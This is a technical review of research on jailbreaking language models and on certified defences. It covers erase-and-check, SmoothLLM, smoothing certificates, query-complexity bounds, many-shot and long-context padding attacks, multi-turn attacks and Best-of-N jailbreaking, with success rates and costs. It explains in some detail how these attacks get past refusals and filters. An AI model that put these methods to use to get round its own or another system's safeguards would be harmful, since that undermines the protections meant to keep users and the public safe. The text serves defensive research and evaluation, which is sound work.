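Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts, and 760,099 checks would block practically all of them. But the mistakes are not independent, because a filter tends to give similar texts the same label. Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, and it passed 99.2% of harmless prompts with up to six scattered deletions. However, ChatGPT had written those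 prompts on subjects such as solar energy and Halloween traditions, which are easy to distinguish from requests for help with a crime.

The guarantee itself causes some false alarms. Suppose the filter flags "Explain how burglars open this lock", and a locksmith asks the same thing but adds "so that I can design a better one". The procedure must block the locksmith's question because the addition is shorter than 20 tokens. It cannot distinguish honest context from an attack, and a better filter could avoid this false alarm only by passing the short version too.

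Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the deletions. This caught more than 90% of prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens, while the filter alone caught none of those with a 20-token suffix. The proof would guarantee a detection rate of only 30%, the chance that the random sample includes the exact deletion that restores the plain request. The higher rate depends on the filter also flagging deletions that come close to restoring it. The researchers optimised the suffixes against the filter alone, so an attack designed for the random version might do better.

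### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

Randomized smoothing is an older method from image recognition. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and picks the most common label. A small change to the original image changes the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the result if a clear majority of the copies had the same label.

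Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to chatbots in *SmoothLLM*. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly replaces a percentage of the characters in each, and gets a reply to each copy. A judge decides which replies are jailbreaks, and the defence returns a reply that agrees with the majority. This works well against GCG because GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish that stops working after a few changes.

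The guarantee assumes that the suffix is what Robey and colleagues call k-unstable, meaning that it fails if and only if at least k of its characters change. In their attacks on Llama 2, the prompt averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters in a prompt of that length means replacing 16. If k = 5, about 99% of copies have enough changes in the suffix to disable it. With ten copies, the defence fails only if at least six still produce a jailbreak, which has a probability below one in a billion.

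SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only fragile suffixes, so it isn't a certificate against every attacker with a given budget. It depends on k, a property of the attack that the attacker controls, and the proof doesn't rule out a sturdier suffix of the same length. By contrast, erase-and-check assumes only that the filter recognises the plain request, which the defender can test.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two older models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed and didn't drop to zero at any particular k. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, one fitted curve was

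0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives an attack success rate of about 4.4% after six changes, and the rate never falls below 1.3%. They therefore proposed a weaker assumption, that the attack still succeeds on at most a share ε of the noisy copies once k or more characters of the suffix have changed. In their example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are enough for the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time, though their formula puts its failure rate below one in 10,000.

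That figure is unreliable because the formula needs the 5% to hold for each suffix, while the fitted curve is an average over many. If one suffix in twenty survived every change and the others survived none, the average would also be 5%. The vote would then fail on every suffix that survived, however many copies the defence used, and an attacker would look for those suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes.

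In the original experiments, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. It only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, because PAIR rewrites the request in ordinary language, which still works after a few typing errors. Each extra copy also requires an extra reply, and the noise makes the model less useful. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the typing errors with rewrites that preserve the meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness in tests against three attacks.

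### How many changed tokens smoothing can certify

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) obtained guarantees that don't depend on the attack being fragile. They applied smoothing to a safety detector that reads the prompt, not to the chatbot that answers it.

In the simplest version, the noise masks each token with probability β. Let g be the share of noisy copies of the plain request that the detector flags. Now the attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the noise masks all d of them, and the copy looks the same as it would have without the attack. In the worst case, the detector misses every other copy. The share it flags is therefore still at least

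g − (1 − β^d)

With β = 0.1 and g = 1, the detector flags at least 10% of copies after one replaced token, 1% after two and 0.01% after four. A guarantee that covers several replaced tokens therefore requires an alarm that goes off when the detector flags only a tiny share of the copies. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. When they raised it to 10%, the average certified size fell to zero, because a single replaced token can lower the guaranteed share to 10%.

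The threshold is so low that a provider would have to run the detector about 65,000 times per prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing even one copy flagged at that rate. Chen and colleagues used a million noisy copies of each request to calculate their certificates. The low threshold also leaves little room for mistakes, since a harmless prompt sets off the alarm if the detector flags more than one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless benchmark prompts and caution that this doesn't independently estimate the false-alarm rate.

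On 50 short harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified size was 2.02 replaced tokens when the noise swapped tokens for random ones and 2.00 when it masked them. These numbers are small, but short requests don't allow much larger ones. By the researchers' own annotation, replacing about three tokens was enough on average to remove the harmful meaning, and a detector would be wrong to flag the request after that.

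They also studied attacks at the end of the prompt. The defender adds padding to the end, then applies the noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With 25% noise and Llama 3 8B as the detector, the average certified size was 6.41 token replacements within the noisy region, which doesn't certify a suffix of that length. The attacks in their experiments used 20-token suffixes.

To see what happens with longer requests, Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times in one prompt. The table gives average numbers of replaced tokens, with masking noise and Llama 3 8B:

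| Copies of the request in the prompt | Certified, 10% masked | Certified, 25% masked | Estimated limit before the harmful meaning can disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 8.36 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 14.60 |

The certified size grows at first and then levels off because the formula sets a ceiling on it. With 25% masking, the guaranteed share after seven replaced tokens is at most 0.25⁷, or 0.0061%, which is just above the threshold. After eight, it is at most 0.0015%, which is below the threshold. No request, however long, can therefore get a certificate for more than seven tokens. With 10% masking, the ceiling is four tokens. Heavier masking raises the ceiling but also hides more of the request from the detector.

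The attacker has no such limit, because a longer prompt has more tokens to change. Repetition probably also favours the detector, which needs to recognise only one of the copies. An ordinary long document might contain the harmful part only once, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to such inputs.

The certificates show only that a few tokens aren't enough for an attack, not how many an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues also ran a strong white-box attack with 20-token suffixes on three open-weight models. Under this attack, the models refused 0% to 2% of the time with every deterministic defence, but 62% to 88% of the time with the randomised ones. The researchers think the higher figures greatly overstate the protection. Because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean, the researchers suspect that successful attacks exist and that the randomness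 mainly makes them harder to find.

### Rewording and long added context

The erase-and-check guarantee covers added tokens but not replaced ones, so it no longer applies if an attacker changes one word of the request to a synonym. Smoothing certificates cover replaced tokens but not added or deleted ones.

Neither covers an attacker who translates the request, puts it in code, or splits it into innocent-looking questions across several messages, because each of these methods changes nearly every token. The attacker doesn't need a suffix if some other wording gets past the filter, and the detection rates of 92% and 100% come from requests with an openly stated purpose. The certificates are compatible with Ball and colleagues' proof that a fast filter can't catch every harmful prompt, because each certificate starts from a request that the filter catches and the proof constructs prompts that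 it can't.

Long added context is a problem even where the proof applies. Suppose an attacker puts 10,000 tokens of text in front of a 40-token request. The suffix version of erase-and-check doesn't cover this, because the text comes first. The version for a block inserted anywhere does, but it needs about 50 million checks, many of them on texts thousands of tokens long. So many deletions would also find any passage in a long, harmless document that looks harmful when read alone, so a historian who pastes in a chapter about a poisoning would probably trigger it.

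### How much an attacker can learn from each query

The N·q bound holds only if earlier replies cannot raise the next attempt's chance of success above q. Other proofs address how many queries an attacker needs to learn enough to succeed.

How many guesses an attacker needs depends on what each reply reveals. If a lock with a four-digit code reveals only whether a guess is right, 100 guesses give a 1% chance of opening it. If it also reveals whether a wrong guess is too high or too low, 14 guesses are always enough, because each guess can be chosen to rule out about half of the remaining codes.

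Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, apply this idea to classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker may shift each input by a small distance to make the classifier get as many wrong as possible. The attacker has unlimited computation and knows the task, the distribution of the data and the training method, but not the training examples. Each query reveals only the class that the classifier assigns to one input. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can, with 99% probability, cause at least half as many errors as someone with full knowledge of the classifier could.

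Their lower bound comes from counting. After n yes-or-no replies, the attacker has seen one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of replies, and so ends up with one of at most 2ⁿ attack plans. Let s be the largest share of the classifiers training might have produced on which any one plan works. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most 2ⁿ·s. An attacker who accepts a failure probability of κ therefore needs at least

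log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries

If no plan works on more than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the possible classifiers, the attacker needs about 100 queries. Głuch and Urbanke express this bound in terms of the entropy, or unpredictability, of the decision boundary, which is the border between the inputs the classifier puts in one class and those it puts in the other. When the boundary is harder to predict from the training method alone, even the best plan works on a smaller share of the possible classifiers.

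One of Głuch and Urbanke's examples has two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class. Training examples lie at random points along the segments, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives every input the class of the closest one. Where a segment has a long gap between training examples, the closest example may be on the other segment, so the classifier makes errors there. The attacker doesn't know where the gaps are, and finding one doesn't help locate others far away. They prove that an attacker who wants a large enough share of the possible errors needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples.

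A simplified version of the arithmetic divides the segments into 100 stretches. In each stretch, the attacker must shift inputs either left or right, and the direction that works is random. A plan succeeds if it is right in at least 90 stretches. Any fixed plan succeeds for about 1.5 in 10¹⁷ of the possible classifiers, so with κ = 0.1 the bound is 56 queries. With 1,000 stretches, the bound is about 535.

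A classifier that separates the same two segments with a straight line is much easier to attack. The attacker can find two points on the line by repeatedly halving an interval, and those points determine the line. The number of queries this takes doesn't depend on how many training examples the defender used.

Głuch and Urbanke also show that accuracy can help the defender. For a broad class of training methods, the number of queries needed to attack a classifier with an error rate of 2⁻ᵏ grows in proportion to k. But if the classifier errs on one input in a million and an attacker with full knowledge could cause errors on half of all inputs, their formula guarantees only about 18 queries, even with its unknown constant set to a favourable value.

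### Attacks as a source of training data

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) connects the attacker's queries to the number of training examples a defender needs. Suppose an attacker can find a successful change to every vulnerable input with a fixed number of queries per input, and queries only allowed changes of that input. The defender can then run the same attack on the training examples and add the queried points to the training data. If a classifier labels the enlarged set correctly, this attack fails on those examples. Under some further conditions, the defender needs only slightly more examples than for ordinary learning.

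The theorem also implies that if robust learning requires far more examples than this, no such attacker exists. This rules out only an attacker who never misses a vulnerable input. An attacker who finds nine in ten of them might still need very few queries.

The same paper shows why testing by queries may fail to certify a model. Its example is a very simple kind of classifier, which labels one point on a plane as positive and every other point as negative. No finite number of queries can establish whether the positive point lies close to a given input, because it may be a point the tester hasn't tried. A tester faces much the same difficulty with a model that behaves well on every prompt except one rare string.

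### What carries over to language models

The counting argument applies to any system whose secrets an attacker must learn through its replies. Providers therefore have a reason to make safeguards hard to predict and to reveal little when they block something. But the argument's numbers don't carry over.

A chatbot's reply usually contains much more information than a yes or a no. If a reply can take R different values, the lower bound on queries shrinks by a factor of log₂ R. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry up to as much information as about 1,660 yes-or-no answers, so a proof that an attacker needs at least 1,000 yes-or-no queries might guarantee only that the attacker needs one query when replies are this long. Most of that information will be useless to the attacker, but we can't assume that in the proof.

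The attacker's goal is different too. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker has to cause a large share of all possible errors, while a jailbreaker may need only one answer to one request. Finding most of a model's errors can be hard even when finding one is easy. Their attacker can also make only small changes to an input, whereas a chatbot user can write anything that fits in the context window.

Finally, the bounds assume that the attacker can learn about the classifier only by querying it, so they don't cover open-weight models or attacks that transfer from them to closed models. A lower bound for a hosted chatbot would have to account for what attackers already know from similar models. Better knowledge makes s larger and reduces the number of queries the bound guarantees an attacker will need.

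## Experiments that lengthen the prompt or the conversation

Certificates for chatbots cover a few replaced tokens or a short suffix, but a context window can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. Only experiments show what an attacker can do with the rest of that space. In most of them, more text helps the attacker, but the gain varies and comes partly from the text's content or from the extra tries that a longer conversation allows.

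### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled prompts with invented exchanges, called shots, in which an assistant answers questions that the target model would normally refuse. The attacker puts the real request last and sends the whole text as a single query, so an attack with 256 shots counts as one attempt. The basic version needs API access, because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert a made-up history.

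The experiments covered forbidden requests in four categories, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with insults. Most of them used Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. Anil and colleagues report that the attack did not work at all with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. On the forbidden requests, the rise was gradual:

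| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The judge was about 98% accurate, so the success rates at 8 shots could be due entirely to judging errors. Success was still rising at the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens long. Eliciting insults took less text, with the success rate passing 50% at about 8 shots and 90% at 256.

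The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B for the psychopathy questions, with around 128 shots. Other members of the team repeated the test on Claude 2.0 with their own code and HarmBench, a public set of forbidden requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in that benchmark. All of these models and percentages are long out of date.

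### The power law

A success rate of zero can hide progress. If a model's chance of giving a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, a test with a few hundred requests will probably show no successes either time. Anil and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. Its negative logarithm, averaged over many requests, follows a power law in the number of shots n:

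−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the answer is improbable and zero when the answer is certain. The exponent α determines how fast the left side falls as the attacker adds shots, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on log-log axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets how steeply the line falls.

With the invented values C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the typical probability of the harmful answer after one shot is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. It rises to 0.7% after 4 shots, 14% after 25 and 37% after 100. A defence that doubles C raises the number of shots needed for 37% from 100 to 400. A defence that halves α raises it to 10,000, and if α were zero, extra shots would have no effect. If K were above 1, the probability would also never reach 37%, however long the prompt.

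The same kind of law appeared on six harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, when the team gave the model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 examples of correct answers. The attack therefore seems to exploit in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A defence that removed this ability would also make the model worse at legitimate work.

Anil and colleagues offer a toy explanation in which one component of the model averages a signal over all n examples. The random error in that average shrinks as 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel to a first approximation, and what remains shrinks as 1/n, so the success probability approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1. This shows how a power law could arise, but it falls far short of explaining what happens inside Claude.

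Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had steeper slopes and needed fewer shots, so the team worried that the attack would get stronger as models grew. But size may not always affect the slope. A formula in which size changes only the floor K fitted the results well for an older family of models on two harmless benchmarks.

### Training and warnings against many-shot attacks

Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. Anil and colleagues also trained models to give harmless replies to prompts containing up to ten shots, and tested them with longer ones. This training again raised C and left α about the same. The model became harder to break at any given length, but each additional shot still helped the attacker.

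A cap on prompt length complements this kind of training, because the training can raise the number of shots an attack needs above what the cap allows. The protection can fail if the provider extends the context window, which makes room for more shots, or if the attacker adds a second jailbreak, which can lower C again. In the example above, cutting C from 10 to 5 makes 25 shots as effective as 100 were before. Anil and colleagues found that one such combination of jailbreaks raised the attack's success at every length they tried.

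Without better training, the cap would have to be low. If the prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens were the ones with 205 shots, each shot took about 340 tokens. Limiting the attack to 16 shots, where the highest success rate in any category was 5.9%, would require a cap of about 5,400 tokens, which is shorter than many contracts and research papers.

Changing the prompt worked much better in one test. When Anil and colleagues put a short warning before and after the user's text, the success rate of 205-shot attacks fell from 61% to 2%. Putting twenty examples of refusals before the text only reduced it to 54%. The warning also kept the success rate low for shorter attacks, so it could make a length cap unnecessary for this attack. They did not measure whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests, and they did not report attacks designed to get round it.

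Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, flattened the slope. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with up to 65 shots. They also tested stripping the model's own chat-format markers from user text, which forces an attacker to imitate a dialogue with other labels. On three of four test sets, the fine-tuned model's slope disappeared or reversed. On the fourth, a set of harmful questions, it only became shallower. With 48 shots, training practically eliminated jailbreaks, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

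The two results may be compatible, because Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested within their training range. Even if the slope is flat up to 48 shots, it may not be flat at 500.

Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks on the fourth test set would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They say this is four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports giving the same model prompts of 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack would fit.

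The two teams also got very different results from the untrained model. It was highly vulnerable to 48 harmful shots in Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, but Kim and colleagues found a success rate of practically zero with 16 to 512 shots. The results probably differ because Kim's team labelled the speakers in plain text instead of using the model's own markers. Stripping the markers stopped 48-shot jailbreaks on three of Ackerman and Panickssery's four test sets, even without training. A provider can strip them for a hosted model, but nobody can enforce this on an open-weight model.

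A provider can also let the model reason for longer before it replies. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report that this made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more resistant to a variety of attacks, without training the models against those attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions.

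### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Long attacks take a lot of compute to generate, so it would help if training a model on short ones were enough to protect it against long ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied this for suffixes like those GCG produces. They conclude that to resist a suffix of length M, a model only needs training on suffixes of length proportional to √M.

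Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a single-layer linear transformer that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. An attacker may distort the last M_test examples by a limited amount, after training in which M_train examples were distorted. The part of their bound on the model's error that depends on these lengths is proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴

This is the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so if the test attack becomes four times as long, doubling the length of the training attacks keeps the bound unchanged. The result is an upper bound on the error of a toy model, with unspecified constants, so it doesn't give a safe suffix length for any chatbot.

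Fu and colleagues then trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. GCG's success rate correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train, at above 0.7 on all five models. This is better evidence that both lengths matter than that the square root is the right formula, because any measure that rises with attack length and falls with training length would probably correlate too. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with about 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

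The correlation was inconsistent for the four other suffix attacks. For two of them, training had cut success rates to near zero on most models, leaving little variation. Training on longer suffixes did not help Vicuna against PAIR, which rewrites prompts in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Even the longest suffix in these tests was shorter than a typical shot in a many-shot prompt, so the square-root rule remains untested at the lengths where Anil and colleagues found that training did not flatten the curve.

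### Length without harmful examples

A many-shot prompt is both long and full of harmful examples. Kim and colleagues separated the two by filling prompts with harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, essays, or the dummy Latin that designers use as placeholder text. They tested Llama and Qwen models from 2024 on 50 clearly harmful requests. These are some of their results for Llama 3.1 70B:

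| Approximate length in tokens | Harmful examples | Essays | Dummy text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 49% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 21% | 47% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 91% | 56% |
| 32,000 | 4% | 47% | 28% |
| 64,000 | 4% | 17% | 29% |
| 128,000 | 85% | 15% | 95% |

None of these columns rises steadily. A cap of 64,000 tokens would have kept the harmful examples from reaching 85%, but it would still have allowed essays of around 8,000 tokens, the length at which they worked best.

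Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than content. Their best evidence comes from varying the size of the examples. On Llama 3.1 70B, attacks succeeded 80% to 88% of the time when harmful examples filled all 128,000 tokens, whether there were 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. With 128 medium examples, which filled only a quarter of the space, the success rate was 4%, so the number of examples didn't determine success there. But at 128,000 tokens, essays succeeded 15% of the time and dummy text 95%, a difference that length can't explain. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate for dummy text peaked at 42% at around 16,000 tokens and fell to 5% at 128,000.

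In most of the experiments, including those in the table, the prompt also opened with an instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules, so the padding was not the only influence on the results. With an ordinary instruction instead, attacks with 512 harmful examples still succeeded 78% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B and 92% on Qwen 2.5 7B, but never on Llama 3.1 8B. The judge was also instructed to treat a model's agreement as a strong sign of harm, so it might have counted a response that agreed and then rambled as a success. This seems most likely near the end of the context window, where models are least reliable.

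In the same study, Kim and colleagues found that adding shots on Llama 3.1 8B made the harmful answer steadily more probable by Anil's measure, but the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. The fall in negative log-probability that the power law describes therefore doesn't establish that the attack will ever work in practice.

Before instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B was more vulnerable to harmful examples than to harmless ones, but after tuning it was more vulnerable to the harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. This training may have taught the model to recognise a run of harmful examples without making it safer in long contexts generally.

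In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded each of 80 forbidden requests with long, harmless passages on a related subject, without adding harmful examples or an instruction to drop the rules. The attack's success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it became worse at carrying out the request.

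Attacks succeeded most often when the request came before the padding and much less often when it came after. Shah and colleagues suggest that software for long documents should always put the user's request at the end, which would cost a provider almost nothing and would not change the permitted length. An attacker who controls the whole prompt could presumably still write the request into the document.

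In Shah's experiments, padding with random web code helped the attacker far less than padding with related passages, but Kim and colleagues got some of their best results with dummy Latin. The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether related padding generally works better. Kim's prompts ended with the request and usually began with a jailbreak instruction, which the dummy text may have strengthened, whereas Shah's prompts had no such instruction.

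For comparison, Shah's team also ran a many-shot attack, which succeeded on 45% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 50% of those to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack therefore still worked on some models newer than Claude 2.0, but these results do not show whether it works on models released in 2026.

### One long prompt or many short ones

An attacker who pays by the token can buy a few long attempts or many short ones. Shah and colleagues write the number of attempts as

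N = B / (P + L)

where B is the total token budget, P is the length of the request and L is the length of the padding. They set P at 100. For each request and each padding length, they estimated the per-attempt success probability p from 100 runs, calculated 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averaged the results over all requests.

| Token budget B | Attempts without padding | Best padding length L | Attempts at that length |
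| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 5 |

Padding beat repetition at every budget examined, and the best length tended to grow with the budget. Part of this growth is arithmetic, since a 10,000-token budget doesn't cover even one prompt with 10,000 tokens of padding. The rest probably comes from differences between requests. On a request with p = 0.05, a hundred plain attempts have a 99% chance of at least one success, so further attempts add little. On a request with p = 0, plain attempts never succeed, but padding may raise p above zero.

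However, the method is somewhat biased against short prompts. A request that succeeds on one plain attempt in 200 has a 61% chance of failing in all 100 runs. In that case, the calculation would put its chance of success at zero, although it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. This error grows with the number of attempts, so it could account for some of padding's advantage at the larger budget.

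Leaving out the tokens in the replies has the opposite effect. If replies were counted at 500 tokens each, a budget of 10,000 tokens would allow about 17 plain attempts or 6 with 1,000 tokens of padding, and padding would look even better. The budget also excludes the work of writing the padding, which an attacker can do once with a small model.

For a provider, a cap on attempts gives less protection than it seems to if prompts can be very long. In this calculation, a limit of five attempts would not have constrained an attacker with 50,000 tokens, because five attempts was the best use of that budget. A cap on length forces the attacker to use short prompts, which makes the number of attempts matter more.

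### Conversation turns

An attacker can also spread tokens over several messages, starting with innocent questions and working towards the forbidden one. Wolf and colleagues' conversation theorem allows for an attack that gets longer as the model replies, but it doesn't predict how many turns a real attack needs.

*AutoAdv* (2025) describes an automated attacker that adjusts each message to the last reply. It reports a success rate of 86% within five turns and 35% with a single turn. Most of this improvement could come from having five tries rather than from the conversation. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, though real repeated attempts would do somewhat worse because requests differ in difficulty.

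*MultiBreak* (2026) avoids this problem by counting each conversation as one attempt. The advantage over single prompts grew with the number of turns, and in the categories where single prompts did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. However, the benchmark groups its conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak took, and the single prompts came from a different method. Because the conversations had a record of success and the single prompts did not, the extra turns may explain only part of the advantage.

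In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework to compare them more fairly. They fixed the number of turns, retries, messages to the target and sampled strategies, because an attack that may retry each of five turns three times can send far more than five messages. Fixing these budgets changed the ranking of the attacks substantially, and some methods lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also had a substantial effect on the ranking. With the budgets and judge held constant, the way an attack wrote its messages accounted for most of the remaining differences. Repeated random sampling from a single fixed strategy could rival more elaborate methods of inventing new strategies.

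Zhang and colleagues then combined the best parts of two attacks. The combined attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 target models, so the success rate of any one existing attack is probably lower than what an attacker could achieve with the same number of turns.

An attacker could easily get around a cap on turns if the whole conversation could be put into one message. In *M2S* (2025), single prompts made from successful multi-turn jailbreaks often worked as well as the originals, and on many models they worked better. This suggests that an existing attack can be reduced to fewer turns and remain about as effective. It doesn't show that single prompts are as easy to discover, because these were made from conversations that had already succeeded.

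Some attackers can succeed without multiple turns or long prompts. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model to talk an AI agent into misusing its tools. On the hardest tasks, the success rate during training peaked at 77.4% with up to three turns and at 73.1% with a single turn and a larger token allowance. The single-turn attacker settled on prompts of about 70 tokens, although it could have written far more. Without a penalty for gibberish, it often used all 1,024 tokens, but filled them with repetition instead of a longer plan.

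## Experiments that repeat the attempt thousands of times

An attacker whose prompts are short and crude can still send many of them. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. The attack makes small random changes to the surface form of a request, sends the result and checks the reply. It repeats this, starting from the original request each time, until an attempt succeeds or the attempts run out. It doesn't need access to the model's weights, and it doesn't use refusals to guide later attempts.

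### The original experiment

For text, the changes were random capitals, shuffled letters inside words and a few altered characters, mild enough that a person could still read the request. Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench and allowed up to 10,000 versions of each. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers then read every reply it flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete.

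A single unmodified attempt succeeded on one of 159 requests (0.6%) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 10,000 modified attempts, the success rates were 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are from 2024, and these rates do not describe the models people use today.

| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cost of the run | GPT-4o | Cost of the run |
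| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 41% | $14 | 49% | $9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | $135 | 74% | $87 |
| 10,000 | 78% | $1,352 | 89% | $866 |

The costs are totals and include the cost of running the judge. The first tenfold increase in spending raised the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22 percentage points, and the second raised it by another 15.

On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, so a cap of 100 attempts per request would have prevented fewer than half of the successes. On the Gemini models, only 22% to 30% did, so the same cap would have prevented most of the successes.

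The human review may have made the final rates too low. The program stopped trying a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply. If the researchers later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though the attack had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues say this is why some curves flatten at large N. Their generous definition of success, however, raises the rates.

The attack also worked with image and audio inputs, using up to 7,200 versions of each request. For images, the researchers varied the font, size, colour and position of the written request. This succeeded for 56% of requests on GPT-4o and 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lower rates than with text. For audio, they varied the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a spoken request, and success ranged from 59% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 87% on DiVA, an open-source model.

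Two defended models resisted the attack somewhat better. One was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The attack still succeeded on 52% of requests. The other was Cygnet, a commercial system that adds undisclosed defences. The attack succeeded on only 5% of requests at first, but on 67% after the researchers tuned the system prompt. Cygnet cut off most of the replies that the judge flagged, but often after it had given some harmful information.

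### Why changing the prompt helps

Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without changing it. On three leading models at temperature 1, 500 modified versions succeeded for between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as 500 identical copies. With images, identical attempts never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable token every time, so the same prompt gets nearly the same reply. Repeating an identical prompt at this setting gained almost nothing on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, but modified prompts kept working. Their final success rate on text was only 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. A provider can't stop this attack by removing randomness from sampling, because the attacker also changes the prompts at random.

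The prompts that succeed usually fail when sent again. When the researchers resent them 100 times at temperature 1, they worked 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio, which the paper summarizes as about 20% overall. Selecting prompts that succeeded partly by luck would produce this pattern. Suppose that among 1,000 versions of a request, ten have a 50% chance of success and the other 990 have a 0.5% chance. Sending each version once would give about ten successes, five from each group. Resending those ten prompts would then work about 25% of the time, compared with an average of 1% for all versions.

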